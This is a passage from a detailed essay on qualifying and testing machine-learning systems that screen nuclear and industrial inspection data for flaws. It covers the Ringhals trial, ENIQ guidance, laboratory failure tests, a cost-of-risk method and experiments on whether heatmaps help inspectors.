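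The qualification had an open stage, in which inspectors may study the test pieces beforehand, and a blind stage. Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI shipped mock-ups from the United States, and the Swedish qualification body examined and approved them.

In the blind stage, the network had to flag every known flaw before the analysts could begin, and a single miss would have ended the attempt. The analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the rest of the data, and made their own judgments. According to Esp, everyone who took the test passed.

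A 100% requirement is strict, but its value depends on the number of flaws, which EPRI Journal doesn't give. It also gives no pass rate for analysts working without the network. EPRI supplied both the mock-ups and the network, so it would be useful to know how the organisers kept the test data separate from the development data, though they may well have done so properly.

The plant first used the system in mid-2025. Trueflaw's chief executive dates both the qualification and the first inspection to May (Virkkunen, 2025, *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*), while *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), dates the inspection to 3 June. ASNT names WesDyne as the inspection company and says the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) issued the qualification. Energy Central identifies the reactor as Ringhals Unit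 3.

At first, the analysts didn't trust the network and read all the data themselves. Within several days, they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the next outage the plant relied on it from the start.

The analysts can't have learned much about the network's miss rate in those few days. Suppose the head had two real cracks and the network flagged both. By the formula for a run without misses, that would demonstrate a POD of only 0.05^(1/2), or 22%. If the head had no cracks, the results would demonstrate nothing about POD. The analysts did learn that the flags were sensible and that they agreed with the network about the sound data. Their confidence may have been justified, but the blind trial was much better evidence for it. Experiments on over-reliance can test whether people keep checking a tool after such a good start.

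Most of what is publicly known about the system comes from its developers. EPRI wrote the account of the field trial, and Trueflaw's *AI evaluation of ultrasonic test data successfully completed during field trials* (2022) is a press release. EPRI Journal interviewed EPRI's own staff, and Virkkunen runs the company that built the network. EPRI also gave the Ringhals project the award that Energy Central reports. SQC's blind trial is the main independent test, so the number and sizes of the flaws used in it would be the most useful figures to publish.

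The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) provides some outside support. In an NRC-sponsored presentation, it judged that machine-learning systems were nearly able to pass the US tests for head penetrations, although the independent checks it describes concern welds.

### The cost of a crack outside the flagged data

If nobody reads the unflagged data, the chance of finding a crack is s × h, where s is the network's detection rate and h is the analyst's. EPRI argues that h goes up when a person has 141 metres to read instead of 7 kilometres. Suppose a tired analyst finds 85% of cracks in the full data, and an analyst with a shortlist recognises 95% of the flagged ones. These figures are invented, since no one has measured either rate.

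The network then needs to flag at least 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%, of cracks for the plant to break even. The alternative is for analysts to read the flagged data first and then everything else. If they still find 85% of the cracks that the network missed, the detection rate is

0.95s + 0.85(1 − s)

| Cracks that the network flags | Found if the rest goes unread | Found if analysts also read the rest |
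|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 94.0% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 93.0% |

Reading the rest makes a big difference if the network is mediocre but adds less than one percentage point if it is excellent, in which case Vattenfall would be right to save the time. The right-hand column is somewhat optimistic because it ignores any difficulty that the network and the analysts share.

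The plant therefore needs to know s quite precisely. If the blind trial had 30 similar flaws and the network found them all, the lower bound on s would be 90.5%, and s × h could be as low as about 86%. A perfect score would then show only that the new arrangement was about as good as a tired analyst. With 60 flaws, the lower bound on s rises to 95%. In either case, the true value of s could be much higher than the bound, especially if the trial used unusually difficult flaws.

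A frozen network also repeats its mistakes. If it misses a crack in one outage and the next recording is nearly identical, it will probably miss the crack again, and the same network at another plant will probably miss a crack that produces a similar recording. A fresh analyst might catch it, but people can repeat mistakes too, as they did for 12 years at Palisades. In both cases, the best hope is that the crack grows enough to become obvious before it leaks.

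EPRI (2025) also promotes a more cautious use, in which the network supports the independent second review that the US industry requires. A miss by the network matters much less if a first analyst has read all the data. At the other extreme, Virkkunen describes a system for hollow axles, in use since 2019, in which the inspector looks only at the places the AI has marked.

### What European guidance asks of a network

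The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a group led by nuclear utilities, wrote its guidance on such systems four years before Ringhals. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, distinguishes four uses. The model can check the data after a person has finished, alert a person who still reads everything, reduce what the person has to read, or do the whole analysis alone. ENIQ concludes that all four need qualification, because even a second opinion can influence the analyst. The Ringhals system is the third type, for which ENIQ wants qualification to concentrate on detection, because the analyst relies on the model for the areas where it finds nothing.

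As in any European qualification, the company has to submit a written case, which ENIQ calls a technical justification. For a conventional inspection, much of this is physical reasoning. Engineers can explain why a crack at a certain angle returns a weak echo, test a few of the worst cases and argue that easier flaws will show up too. ENIQ accepts that a trained model will depend more on experiments, and it doesn't expect the company to justify every parameter. It asks the company to:

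- describe the algorithm well enough for others to assess how it might fail
- show that the training data cover the inspection, represent both flaws and sound material, and have no harmful bias
- disclose any virtual or simulated flaws
- keep separate data for training, testing and qualification
- choose suitable measures of performance, such as a POD curve, and state how uncertain they are
- show that the model works on data it has never seen, and freeze it before the trials

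None of these requires a reason for an individual flag. ENIQ comes closest, by asking for enough evidence to understand how the important parameters affect the model's decisions. It puts much more weight on failure modes than on explanations, and the UK's nuclear regulator takes a similar position.

In a conventional trial, the worst cases are flaws that return poor signals. ENIQ suggests also including flaw types that were rare in the network's training data, because the network may fail on them even if any inspector would recognise them. For the head-penetration network, cracks running around the tube are an obvious candidate.

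Another suggestion is to watch the false-call rate as an early warning. Flaw-free data greatly outnumber flaws, so a model that meets unfamiliar data should first produce extra false calls. The 13% flag rate on the unfamiliar setup is consistent with this. But if a worn probe weakened all the signals, the network might flag less and miss more, and the falling flag rate could look like an improvement. A plant should probably investigate both rises and falls in the rate.

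ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for machine learning instead of separate open and blind trials. This protects against a model that has effectively seen the answers, but it also removes the conventional open trial, in which the inspection team has to explain and justify its results in full detail to the qualification body. Ringhals kept both trials.

ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) is the general document above the recommended practices. The only machine-learning item in the new edition's list of major changes is the addition of Recommended Practice 13 to an appendix. The document still describes open trials as preferable for procedures and equipment, and it does not discuss the different advice for trained models.

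It also keeps the requirement that the procedure set out, clearly and traceably, all the decision steps by which inspectors combine and interpret results. A procedure that doesn't describe them fully is unsuitable for qualification. ENIQ's stated reason is that an incomplete procedure depends too much on the expert who applies it. A frozen network doesn't have that problem, because it gives the same output whoever runs it, although the rule taken literally could exclude any model whose steps no one can read. The rule still makes sense for the analyst's part, including the steps for dismissing a flag. Clear steps for this might have made the Palisades analysts justify their belief about the inner surface.

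Virkkunen of Trueflaw, which developed the network, and Ola Johansson of SQC, which later approved it, both helped write Recommended Practice 13. Such overlap is common in a small technical field, and the other contributors included the European Commission's research centre and inspection bodies from several countries. The overlap is still a reason to want the trial results published.

Outside the nuclear industry, Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore structures, has issued a guidance note on AI in inspection. The note lists explainability among the matters to consider, along with data quality, validation and human oversight. It is advisory and doesn't replace any qualification requirement.

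ENIQ's general methodology already has a place for explicit failure modes. If the technical justification reveals a shortcoming, the company must state it there, and the qualification body should put it on any certificate. If experience at the plant later contradicts the qualification results, the parties should analyse the consequences and update the file. Evidence such as the log from the American trial could go into that file. Retraining the network in response would be harder than it was in 2022, because any change to a frozen model has to go back to the qualification body. One option ENIQ mentions is to let a second copy learn from new inspections while the qualified copy stays in use, then submit the second copy as the next version.

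## Finding where weld-inspection models fail: tests for the US nuclear regulator

A blind trial like the one at Ringhals can show that a network performs well, but even a perfect score doesn't show where the network would start to fail. To find those limits, engineers can give the network recordings of known flaws, vary conditions such as the type of flaw, its position or the probe, and note where errors appear. Two US national laboratories have run such tests for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Pacific Northwest (PNNL) tested a commercial product, and Oak Ridge tested a network it had built.

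### Forty flaws and two versions of a network

PNNL's test used dissimilar-metal welds, which join parts made of different metals, such as a carbon-steel nozzle and a stainless-steel pipe. The coarse grains in the weld metal scatter sound and can hide a crack. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) ran scans of mock-up welds through Box, a system made by Trueflaw, which also developed the Ringhals network. Most of the mock-ups were pipes 12 to 14 inches across. The mock-ups contained mainly thermal fatigue cracks, which come from repeated heating and cooling, and a few notches cut with electric sparks.

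The team scanned each weld from both sides, following the same procedure used to collect Box's training data. These conditions were favourable, so the results provide little evidence of how well Box would perform with an unfamiliar setup.

A Level 3 inspector compared every indication with the known flaws. The first indication of each flaw counted as a detection, and an indication that matched no known flaw counted as a false call. The inspector rejected repeat indications of the same flaw and any indication with a size of zero, which counted as neither.

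The April 2025 version of Box found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40. The lower 95% bound on that rate was about 81%. Of the graded calls, 44% were correct, so there were about 47 false calls. The analyst would have more work than this because the graded calls exclude rejected indications. In one published example, Box produced six indications for two flaws. Three were repeats and one had no size, but an analyst would still have to look at all six.

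A newer version arrived in June or July (PNNL's two accounts differ) and found every flaw. Elen, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, reports that it also made more false calls, but doesn't say how many. Trueflaw may have taught the network to recognise flaws like the three it had missed, or the new version may just flag more of everything. Comparing the two versions at the same false-call rate would distinguish these explanations.

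PNNL also doesn't report the type, size or position of the three missed flaws. An analyst who knows only that Box finds 92.5% of flaws has reason to be careful but doesn't know where to look harder. PNNL knows what is in its specimens, so it could presumably publish these details easily.

### From saw cuts to cracks

An older Oak Ridge study does give results for each flaw. In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (2023), Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer trained a convolutional network to detect whether a B-scan (an ultrasonic cross-section) showed a flaw. In most tests, they trained it on one specimen and tested it on others, so that it couldn't score well by memorising the specimen.

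They first trained the network on a thick stainless-steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 100 mm long and 30% as deep as the plate. The main question was whether it would then recognise thermal fatigue cracks:

| Test specimen | Flaws | Flaw images flagged | Sound images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner plate | 4 saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| Whole pipe | 3 cracks, 4 saw cuts | 89% | 14% |
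| Pipe section | 3 cracks | 31% | 8% |

The network flagged between 83% and 100% of the images of each crack in the whole pipe, so it had learned something that saw cuts and cracks have in common. *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects* (Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli, 2024), a conference paper first presented in 2023, also reports that training on saw cuts generalised well to cracks.

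The pipe section is the exception. Its cracks were on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross the weld metal in both directions. Their position seems to have mattered more than their size. Sun and colleagues also attribute the poor result partly to the cracks being small, but the network flagged only 16% of the images of the largest crack, compared with 54% for the smallest. The largest crack was 70 mm long and went 66% of the way through the wall, which made it the deepest flaw in the study.

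These percentages count images, not whole flaws. The largest crack appears in roughly 75 neighbouring images, so 16% still means about 12 flagged images, and an analyst who opened any of them might find the crack. At 0%, the analyst has no flagged images to open. Oak Ridge got this result when it trained and tested a network on the same two specimens with a different probe. According to Elen and colleagues, the network missed all 128 crack images but was still 73% accurate, because it passed all 352 sound ones.

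Adding the saw cuts from the thinner plate roughly doubled the training data. The network then flagged 95% of the crack images in the pipe section, but also 50% of the flaw-free ones. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 62%, even though the earlier network had missed most of the crack images. For screening, I would much rather have the less accurate network, even though analysts would have to read half of the flaw-free data.

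Training on cracks worked badly. A network trained on the three cracks in the pipe section wrongly flagged 67% of the defect-free images in one plate and 99% in the other, but flagged nothing in the whole pipe. A network trained on the three cracks in the whole pipe flagged 92% of the saw-cut images from the same pipe, but only 2% and 20% of those from the two plates.

The amount of training data could explain much of the difference in results, since the two sets of real-looking cracks provided only 138 and 80 flaw images, compared with 406 from the first plate. The second network's success within its own pipe also suggests that it had learned the characteristics of that pipe. A fair test of whether saw cuts are better training material than real-looking cracks would need equal numbers of images of each flaw type from several specimens.

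Mixing the two types helped. When Oak Ridge retrained the pipe-section network on the saw cuts from the whole pipe, the network flagged 89% and 83% of the flaw images in the two plates, and its false-flag rates fell to 9% and 22%.

### When the equipment changes

Changes to the inspection setup reduced detection even more than changes to the flaws did. The network trained on the first plate had learned from sound sent in at 45 degrees. At 60 or 70 degrees, it missed every flaw image, even though the images showed the same four saw cuts it had trained on. Oak Ridge also switched from a probe that sends shear waves to one that sends longitudinal waves. The network then flagged 35% of the flaw images from the training plate and none from the other three specimens.

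In all of these tests, the network also flagged none of the sound images. It flagged nothing except in the training plate scanned with the longitudinal-wave probe, so in every other test an analyst would have seen what looked like a clean weld. A plant can't count on extra false calls to give early warning of unfamiliar data, as ENIQ suggested they could. They would have given no warning here, but they would have in another test, in which a network trained at 60 degrees flagged 84% of the sound images at 45 degrees.

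Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) keep the inspection procedure fixed and vary the specimen in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*. They train several types of model on about 500 samples from one weld specimen and test them on three other specimens. The inputs include a few compact measurements of the signals as well as whole images. They report that the models generalise well, though their summary gives no detection or false-call rates. The reported generalisation is consistent with the Oak Ridge results, in which the largest failures came from changing the procedure.

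### A failure table for the analyst

An analyst in the middle of an outage is unlikely to read a 60-page assessment. The Oak Ridge results for the network trained on the first plate can be reduced to a few lines. The errors in this table are Oak Ridge's, but the actions are only suggestions:

| Condition | Observed error | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Beam at 60 or 70 degrees instead of 45 | Missed all flaw images | Discard the output and rescan at 45 |
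| Longitudinal-wave probe instead of shear-wave | Missed all flaw images in three of four specimens | Discard the output |
| Dissimilar-metal weld instead of stainless steel | Missed 93% and 98% in two specimens | Discard the output |
| Signal strength not adjusted to match the training data | Misses in one plate rose from 17% to 72% | Correct the recording and run it again |
| Crack on the far side of the weld from the probe | Missed 69% | Scan from both sides, or read all the data |
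| Flaw inside the weld metal | Missed 46% of the images of one saw cut, against 6% to 9% for the other three in the plate | Read the weld area even if nothing is flagged |

The first four conditions are known before anyone looks for a flaw. Software could check most of them against the settings stored with the recording and refuse to run, which would be safer than relying on the analyst to remember a warning.

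The last two entries in the table are harder to act on. The analyst can't know that a crack is inside the weld metal before finding it, so they have to treat the whole area as unscreened every time. That would use up much of the time the network was supposed to save. The alternative is to improve the network or the scan until the entry can be removed from the table.

Each table also applies to only one model. Elen and colleagues show results from two Oak Ridge networks trained on the same plate and tested on the same pipe. One missed 8 of 270 flaw images and wrongly flagged no sound ones. The other, which looked for anything unusual, missed 1 of 269 flaw images but wrongly flagged 183 of 327 sound images. Trueflaw's Box would need its own table, and so would each new version.

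### What the specimens leave out

A map made this way covers only the conditions found in the specimens. Oak Ridge's flaws were saw cuts, spark-cut notches and thermal fatigue cracks, all made on purpose. The study did not cover flaws left by welding, such as trapped slag, or harmless echoes from the shape of the pipe. Neither laboratory lists stress corrosion cracks among its test flaws, although these cracks are a well-known problem in reactor piping. PNNL left out scans of cast stainless steel because no suitable procedure existed.

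Oak Ridge's full collection contains 140 sets of scans, covering eight specimens with up to ten combinations of probe and angle and two scanning directions. The published tests used a small part of it, mostly one probe at 45 degrees. Some tests also changed several things at once. The pipe section differed from the training plate in flaw type, shape, thickness and crack position, so the "far side" line in the table is a reasonable interpretation, but the tests did not isolate that cause.

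More specimens are available. PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026) describes a library of hundreds of NRC-owned components, many with flaws made for testing and some from cancelled plants. A plant could still have a condition that nobody thought to include.

So far, the findings seem to have stayed in reports, slides and meetings. The laboratories don't describe any warning in Box for conditions where a model is known to perform poorly. The Oak Ridge network has no such warning either, and Sun and colleagues note that this type of network returns an answer for any input. They recommend adding an estimate of confidence, and suggest recording details of the model and the inspection procedure as "essential variables", the settings that define what a qualification covers. This would put some failure modes into the procedure, which analysts have to follow.

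The work was always meant mainly for regulators. According to NRC slides from 2021, its purpose was to provide a technical basis for decisions on industry requests and changes to inspection codes. NRC (2026) published the agenda for a January 2026 meeting, which includes sessions on the PNNL evaluation, human factors and a protocol for qualifying AI. PNNL was still evaluating an AI screening tool in June 2026.

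### The price of a missed crack

A failure table shows where a network is weak, but a plant's operator still has to decide whether to use the network. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this decision. ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British regulatory principle that requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The team includes staff from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

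They define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's output. If s is the true state of a weld and o is the model's output, then

R = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × C(o, s)

where C is the cost of whatever the company does in response, including any failure that follows. The company calculates R for each option, including its existing practice, and chooses the lowest. It then continues testing the model only while the results could save more than the tests cost. Beyond that point, Di Francesco and colleagues consider the model risk ALARP.

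Their example is a neural network that sorts weld X-rays into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity and lack of penetration (weld metal doesn't fill the joint). In a test on 246 images, it classified 2 of the 64 cracked welds as sound. The team estimates the miss rate cautiously by adding one imaginary result to each class, which gives (2 + 1)/(64 + 4), or 4.4%. The network classified none of the 60 welds with lack of penetration as sound, but its estimated miss rate for them is still 1.6% rather than zero.

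An unrepaired crack costs an average of £48,750 in the example, so a 4.4% chance of missing one adds about £2,150 to the expected cost of each cracked weld. The table shows the expected total for each weld:

| True state | Person reads every X-ray | Network alone | Person checks the network's severe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
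| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

In the last column, a person sees only the welds that the network classifies as having cracking or lack of penetration. This avoids needless repairs but misses any cracks that the network classifies as sound. It is still cheaper overall than having a person read everything if more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound and the three defects are equally common. The rule would therefore favour letting the network decide which welds the person sees in most projects.

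That conclusion depends heavily on the cost of failure. If all the defects were cracks, the threshold would be about 87% sound welds. If failures were also ten times as expensive, the threshold would rise to nearly 99%. A serious reactor failure could cost far more than that.

It also depends on the assumption that the human inspector never makes a mistake. Di Francesco and colleagues chose this assumption because it sets the hardest standard for the network to meet, but their method can use realistic error rates instead. With their costs, an inspector who missed more than about 4% of cracks would be more expensive than the network alone, even on cracked welds. The inspectors in Xia and colleagues' experiment missed far more than 4% of small cracks.

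The same method can be used to estimate the monetary value of further testing. For 100 X-rays showing lack of penetration, the team calculates that perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth £5,107. Here the options have fairly similar costs, so better information could change the choice. For sound welds, more testing is worth nothing because it isn't expected to change the decision.

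I think the rule is weaker than ALARP, the principle it is named after. Choosing the lowest expected cost treats a pound of harm and a pound of savings as equal, whereas ALARP, as the team defines it, requires a company to keep reducing risk until the cost is disproportionate. A regulator could fix this by giving harm extra weight in C.

Di Francesco and colleagues give explanations a limited role in the method, using them to look for failure modes. They use heatmaps and counterfactual analysis, which changes an image in small steps until the network's answer changes. They tried both on an X-ray that the network had correctly classified as lack of penetration. The heatmap highlighted the dark line where the metal was missing, and some of the changes needed to turn the answer into "no anomaly" were in the same area. The team treats the match between the heatmap and the visible defect as evidence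 that the network's classification had a valid basis. A mismatch would have required a risk assessment.

Neither explanation changes any number in the formula, and one correctly classified image can't reveal much about failures. Examining the two missed cracks and the seven porous welds that the network classified as sound would have been more useful.

An explanation or a failure table could change the calculation by showing that "cracking" should be split into more than one scenario. Suppose a network misses 2% of near-side cracks and 50% of far-side ones, and one crack in 20 is on the far side. The overall miss rate is 4.4%, the same as in the X-ray example, but more than half of the missed cracks are on the far side. A plant that knew this could scan the welds at risk of far-side cracks from both sides, or have a person read them in full, and leave the rest to the network. With only the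 average, it would have to use the same approach for every weld.

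## Heatmaps for inspectors: do they help, and are they true?

Di Francesco and colleagues used a heatmap to check one correct classification of a weld X-ray. Many developers show heatmaps to inspectors, expecting them to improve the inspectors' decisions. None of the teams described so far tested this by showing explanations to some inspectors but not others. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, one with factory workers and one with radiologists.

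### Circuit boards at Siemens

The factory experiment took place at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Workers looked at photographs of printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. They had 35 minutes for 200 photographs, which covered four types of board. In 28 of the photographs, a component was missing, wrong or faulty. Workers could always compare the board with a photograph of a faultless one.

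An AI gave each photograph a quality score from 0 to 100, based on its similarity to a separate set of photographs of faultless boards. The team told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. With 90 as the cut-off, the AI alone found 26 of the 28 defects and wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 faultless boards, a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

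The team randomly assigned workers to two groups. One group saw only the score, while the other also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the board that looked least like a faultless board. Both groups had the same photographs, AI and threshold, so any difference in results should come from the heatmap.

The 56 participants were all the available workers on one shift, with 28 in each group. The team excluded six who ran out of time, one who approved every board and one who did far worse than the rest of their group. This left 22 workers with the score alone and 26 with the heatmap. They had almost 14 years of experience on average.

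| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0) |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4) |
| Correct AI results followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 5.1 points |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 10.5 points |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | Not significant |

Workers with the heatmap found about 3 more of the 28 defects, with an interval of 1 to 5, and the heatmap didn't slow them down. Excluding the six workers who ran out of time could have hidden a difference in speed, but five of them were in the score-only group.

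The exclusions matter a little more for detection. Senoner and colleagues repeat the analysis with different exclusions in the supplement to their preprint. The gain in detection is 11.6 points with all 56 workers. If they put back only the heatmap worker who did far worse than the others, it falls to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The gain in balanced accuracy remains significant in every version.

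The AI alone found 92.9% of the defects, almost the same share as the workers with heatmaps. The workers who saw only the score found far fewer, although the score could have led them to the same 26 defects the AI found. Rejecting every board with a score below 90 would have caught three more defects than the average worker in that group. So the heatmaps brought workers up to the AI's level, mostly by stopping them from dismissing the AI's correct warnings.

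The published averages imply that workers with heatmaps wrongly rejected about 0.5% of faultless boards, compared with 1.7% for the AI and 4.8% for workers who saw only the score.

### When the AI was wrong

The AI made only five errors: two missed defects and three false calls. All 26 workers in the heatmap group saw all five, which gave them 130 chances to correct the AI. The 96.9% in the table therefore represents 126 corrections and 4 failures. The score-only group made 95 corrections in 110 chances, with 15 failures.

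These totals combine both types of error, but missed defects matter far more in safety-critical work. The two defects the AI missed account for 52 of the heatmap group's chances. The group failed only four times in total, so it caught at least 48 of the 52, or 92%. By the same reasoning, the score-only group caught at least 29 of 44, or 66%. Either group could have caught all of them. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the heatmap helped workers find defects the AI had missed, and it could hardly have done so with only two such defects.

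It does give a good estimate of how well people recognise defects that the AI has flagged, which the first section calls h. The heatmap group missed defects 51 times. At least 47 of these were defects that the AI had correctly flagged, so h was about 93%. In the score-only group, h was between 81% and 83%.

That improvement would be valuable at a plant where inspectors see only flagged data. If the AI flags 95% of the flaws, raising h from 82% to 93% increases overall detection from 78% to 88%. The heatmap wouldn't help with flaws the AI doesn't flag.

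### The radiologists

In the medical experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one. A neural network provided a score, and 52 of the radiologists also saw a heatmap. The network alone found 5 of the 7 X-rays with lesions and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 43.

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% of the healthy X-rays to 23%. The groups with and without the heatmap both found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, though the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 4.4.

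The heatmap also seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept the network's errors. With it, they followed 82.1% of the network's correct results, up from 72.4%, and 49.2% of its wrong results, up from 42.3%. A rise in both rates is a sign of over-reliance. The evidence of harm is weak, because the team doesn't report a significance test for the wrong results and there were again only five of them. Still, the result is the opposite of what happened at Siemens.

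Results from other medical studies are also mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that AI support improved results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without it. Explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. In a 2023 study of hospital diagnosis by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that the gain was small because participants also saw deliberately biased AI, which may have reduced their trust.

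### Pointing or explaining

Senoner and colleagues believe that the heatmap helps experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge. A simpler explanation is that it shows them where to look. A worker shown only a score of 70 has to search the whole board for the problem, and may approve the board after finding nothing in five seconds. With a heatmap, the worker can go straight to the bright patch and compare it with the reference photograph.

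The team writes that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's perspective, because the AI is equally accurate in both groups. But it shows the worker where to look, which a single score cannot do. Suppose the software divides a board into 100 squares and averages their similarity to a faultless board. If 99 squares score 0.97 and the one with a missing component scores 0.20, the average is 0.962, compared with 0.970 for a faultless board. The defect barely changes the average, but its square would stand out on a heatmap. This could be how a heatmap reveals a defect even when the score suggests that the board is fine.

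A third experiment supports the simpler explanation. The team gave the circuit-board task to people recruited online, who had no experience of the job:

| | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 142 | 151 | 137 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects found | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The heatmap helped people without expert knowledge find 11.3 points more defects (95% interval 4.8 to 17.7), about the same gain as for the factory workers. If it worked mainly by letting people check the AI against expert knowledge, they should have gained much less. They did have the reference photograph, so they could judge a suspicious spot once they knew where it was.

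To settle the question, a control group could see the score and a plain box around the area the heatmap marks as most suspicious. If this group did as well as the heatmap group, the benefit would come from the location. If the heatmap group did better, the shape and strength of the coloured area would also be useful. Another group could receive a reason without a location, such as "component missing", similar to the codes in the aircraft composite software.

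This experiment would need more people than one shift at Siemens. If results varied as much as they did in Zug, detecting a 5-point difference between the box and the heatmap with the usual statistical power would take about 200 workers across the two groups. The team recruited more people than that online, so cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle.

The answer affects which system to choose. A plain box doesn't require a readable model or even an explanation method, since many object detectors already draw one. If a box provides the whole benefit, the Siemens result supports showing locations but provides little evidence about glass-box models.

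### From circuit boards to rare flaws

One board in seven was defective in the Siemens experiment, and the team acknowledges that workers would normally see far fewer defects. The team argues that the high defect rate had little influence because both groups saw the same boards. Using the same boards makes the comparison fair, but the heatmap's effect could still be larger or smaller when defects are rare.

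The AI flagged 29 boards, of which 26 were defective, so a worker who trusted a flag was right 90% of the time. If only one board in 1,000 were defective, about 95% of the same AI's flags would be false. The experiment can't show whether heatmaps would still help workers at that defect rate.

The type of image probably also matters. Faultless circuit boards of one type look nearly identical, whereas healthy chest X-rays vary. Senoner and colleagues gave this difference as their reason for not repeating the X-ray task with untrained people. Weld scans are more like chest X-rays because the bead, metal grain and probe angle vary even when there is no flaw. I therefore expect the radiologists' results to be the better guide to most nuclear and aerospace inspection. For the radiologists, the heatmap reduced false alarms but did not improve detection.

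Inspectors of ceramic parts for nuclear weapons are closer to the Siemens case, since they use an anomaly map beside the raw image.

### How software computes a heatmap

At Siemens, the heatmap and the score came from the same kind of comparison with faultless boards, so the heatmap was probably quite faithful. A neural network is harder to explain. The radiologists' heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a common method that works backwards from the network's output.

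A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the output for a given class, such as "crack", would change if each value in a grid rose slightly. It averages those changes over the whole grid to get a weight αₖ for feature map Aₖ, and then combines the maps:

heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

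The software then stretches the result so that its values run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. Suppose that a network has two feature maps, each with four cells, and that the weights are 0.5 and −0.2:

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

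The inspector sees a bright patch in the top left corner.

A heatmap can mislead in several ways because of how it is calculated. Its cells may be far larger than the flaw. If a 64 × 64 pixel image has a final grid of 2 × 2 cells, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The stretching step makes the largest value bright even if all the values were tiny. Because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, it can colour a place where a pattern is present but had no effect on the output.

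### The deletion test

Engineers can test a heatmap's faithfulness by removing the parts of the image it marks as most important. If the network used those parts, its confidence should drop quickly.

Suppose a network is 90% confident that an image shows a scratch. The software divides the image into four equal areas and blanks them out one at a time, starting with the brightest on the heatmap. The numbers are invented:

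| Share of image removed | Confidence, heatmap A | Confidence, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Heatmap A ranks the scratch as most important, so the software removes it first and the model's confidence collapses immediately. Heatmap B ranks the scratch last, so confidence stays high for longer. The deletion score is the area under the confidence curve, which is 0.23 for A and 0.75 for B. A lower score is better because it means confidence fell earlier. The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the brightest areas of the heatmap first, so a higher score is better.

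Neither test measures whether the heatmap marks a real flaw. If the network has learned to respond to the edge of the weld bead, a faithful heatmap will mark the edge. An engineer validating the network needs to know that, but an inspector looking for a crack might get more help from an unfaithful heatmap that happened to mark it.

The concern about faithfulness goes back largely to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. The heatmaps from some popular methods hardly changed, although randomizing the weights had erased the network's training. Such heatmaps can look convincing because they follow the outlines of objects, but they reveal nothing about what the network learned.

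### An audit on wafer maps

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied deletion and insertion tests to wafer maps, images that show which chips on a silicon wafer passed or failed an electrical test. The failures often form a pattern, such as a ring or a scratch, that can help engineers find the fault in the production process. The networks had to classify each map as showing one of eight patterns or none.

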